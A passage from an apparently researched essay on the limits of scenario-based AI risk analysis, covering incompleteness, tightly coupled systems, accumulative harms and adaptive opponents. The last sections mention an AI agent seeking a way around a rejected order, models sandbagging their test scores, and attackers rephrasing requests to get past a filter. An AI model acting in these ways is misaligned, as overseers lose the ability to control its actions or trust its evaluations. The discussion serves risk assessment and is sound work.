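| 500 control rooms for five years | 2,500 | 0.0012 a year (once in 830 years) |

In the original chain for the control room, the estimated frequency of a city-wide blackout was 0.0012 per year. After six months at 500 sites, the company could not rule out that unlisted scenarios happen ten times as often as the one it had modelled. Even after five years, it could not rule out that they happen just as often.

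This method is weaker for a new technology. Nuclear engineers can add up decades of operation at similar plants, but a new version of an AI agent may behave so differently that the old version's record is a poor guide. The 500 sites also run the same agent, so they are not 500 independent tests. Kaplan and Garrick's reply about alternatives is also less convincing here, because people have switched power lines by hand for generations and the surprises in that work have had far more time to appear.

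The record also understates how often surprises happen, because analysts add each surprise to the list of scenarios and the count for the "other" category returns to zero. Suppose the company has had to add four new scenarios in 2,500 site-years. That is a rate of 0.0016 surprises per site-year, which is a better guide to the chance of another surprise than a record of zero. The company would still not know how bad the next one would be.

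Murray and colleagues have no such category, although experts had suggested novel scenarios, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars using AI worms. In December 2025, Murray's team thought that favoring historically common attacks might be justified because novel scenarios were probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The following July, OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach. The breach shows that an AI agent already belongs on the list of possible attackers, though one breach does not prove that novel attacks make up a large share of the risk.

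### Is incompleteness a lack of effort?

In the speech *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, almost four decades after the paper with Kaplan, Garrick (2018) still considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But Garrick mostly blamed the people who commission the analyses. Garrick argued that analysts know how to produce more complete ones but do not because regulations do not require it and too many decision makers think complying with regulations is enough.

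Garrick's list of omissions includes damage to roads and communications, accidents at several reactors at once, sabotage, and what staff could do to recover. At Fukushima in 2011, Unit 1 lost its cooling because people had not fully understood how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. AI scenarios often leave out recovery too. When the PocketOS database was deleted, the severity of the harm depended on whether the hosting company could restore the data.

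Epstein is less optimistic in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. When Epstein worked on a risk assessment of the space shuttle's engine software, a colleague, Herb Hecht, pointed out that code that rarely runs fails more often than code that runs all the time. Testing removes the ordinary faults, so the failures that remain in a well-tested system tend to be more severe and to come from rare conditions, often several at once. Epstein believes the same is true of nuclear and chemical plants. Their risk models, procedures and training concentrate on known disturbances, so staff have little practice with anything else.

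Epstein presents this as a personal essay and offers no data on plants. Hecht, however, found that all of the software that failed under three rare conditions had also failed under two, though perhaps less severely. Three quarters of the software that failed under two had also failed under one. If AI agents behave similarly, testers could find many of the worst combinations without trying every set of three. For the switching agent, they might test a late repair together with unusually high demand, and investigate even small errors.

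The two views are partly compatible. More effort would fill many of the gaps on Garrick's list, because people already know about them. It would help less with the combinations that worry Epstein, who therefore values the work of building a risk model more than the number it produces. People who have spent weeks asking how the control room could fail may respond better to a failure that none of them predicted.

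### Accidents in tightly connected systems

A longer list would not help if the form of a scenario is itself the problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are "normal", meaning that certain systems will produce them however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Chin uses Perrow's theory to distinguish risks that follow a linear chain of events from those that do not.

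Chin's historical example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A very large order to sell a type of share contract set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms. US share indices fell abruptly, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value, and recovered within half an hour.

An author could write this as a scenario, with the order as the initiating event. But the middle would be a loop, in which falling prices lead algorithms to sell and their sales push prices down further. Each question appears only once in an event tree, so the tree could include "Do the algorithms sell?" but could not show how far prices would fall after the algorithms had reacted to one another many times.

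STPA can represent the loop because it is based on a diagram of controllers and feedback. Each algorithm is a controller, its feedback is the market price, and its sales change the price that all the others receive. Drawing the diagram would also lead the analyst to ask who can stop the whole group. Chin recommends STPA for non-linear risks for reasons like this. An analyst who also needs a frequency would have to simulate the market.

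Leveson objects to event chains mainly because they start too late. In her view, organisations drift towards danger over months or years, usually under pressure to save money or work faster, and by the time of the accident almost any event could set it off. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description because the company had given up one safeguard after another for reasons that seemed sensible to it. A chain that begins with a woman crossing the road accurately treats these decisions as preconditions, but it makes them look like fixed circumstances.

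Scenario writers can partly answer this objection by giving each precondition a date, an owner and a reason. In Tempe, that would have shown that several safeguards disappeared and nobody added new ones. A list of preconditions still doesn't explain why the company kept making such decisions. STPA is better suited to explaining them because it includes managers and regulators as controllers.

### Harms that build up

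Some harms have no triggering event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, in which a single overwhelming event causes a catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Chin uses this idea to describe a gradual loss of control in which AI systems become capable of more kinds of work, companies adopt them, people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities, and humans eventually have little say over their lives.

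Chin draws this as a flowchart but says it has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Two more of Chin's six categories have a similar problem. Environmental damage from data centres is continuous, and a war that grows out of an AI race between countries "could be triggered by any event". Half of the categories therefore lack the clear initiating event that a risk scenario is supposed to have. The usual calculation starts with how often that event happens per year, so it cannot be applied to them.

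A scenario's preconditions can sometimes include the accumulation. Suppose a faulty update makes every copy of the switching agent black out its city. If 50 of 500 control rooms use the agent, 50 cities lose power. If 450 use it, 450 cities lose power, and the remaining 50 are too few to send much help. Both scenarios have the same initiating event, so comparing them can show how the danger grows as more companies adopt the agent, even though no single company's decision looks reckless.

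This works only if the build-up ends in a sudden event. It does not help when people lose their jobs one at a time, because each loss is already the harm. Murray and colleagues seem right not to claim that their method covers such cases. Tracking a quantity over time and deciding in advance at what level to act is more useful for these harms. The grid company, for instance, could record how many of its staff can still run the network without the agent, and start retraining when that number falls below the number needed for one night shift.

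### Opponents that change their plans

Scenarios usually assign each obstacle a fixed probability of failure, which doesn't account for an attacker who fails and then tries something else. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and an attacker tries five different phrasings of one request. If the filter's success with each phrasing is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A scenario that gave the filter a 10% failure rate would understate that chance about fourfold.

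When Murray and colleagues originally chose a figure of 50% for running malicious code, they already allowed for attackers switching techniques when one fails. If they had split that step into separate techniques, they would have had to model each switch. Defenders also adapt, for example by blocking an account after its third suspicious request, so a scenario that includes the attacker's second attempt should also include the defenders' response to the first.

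An AI system can create the same difficulty without an attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike a pump stopped by a closed valve, an AI agent may look for a way around a rejected order, and it may find one that is missing from the fault tree. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that the older methods assume analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail.

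Wisakanto and colleagues respond by keeping the chain and adding what they call "propagation operators". As Murray and colleagues describe them, these account for influences on the path from hazard to harm, such as somebody who exploits a weakness along the way. An assessor who has traced a false answer from a chatbot to a neighbourhood group would then ask who might spread it on purpose. This question can add routes that a first draft lacks, but the assessor still has to imagine them, which the mechanics with the shortened tree had trouble doing.

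Adaptation can also affect the evidence that goes into a scenario. Murray and colleagues base their estimates on test scores, which are too low if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either problem would lower the estimates in all their scenarios at once. They expect that this possibility would matter more than any other figure if analysts included it in the calculation.
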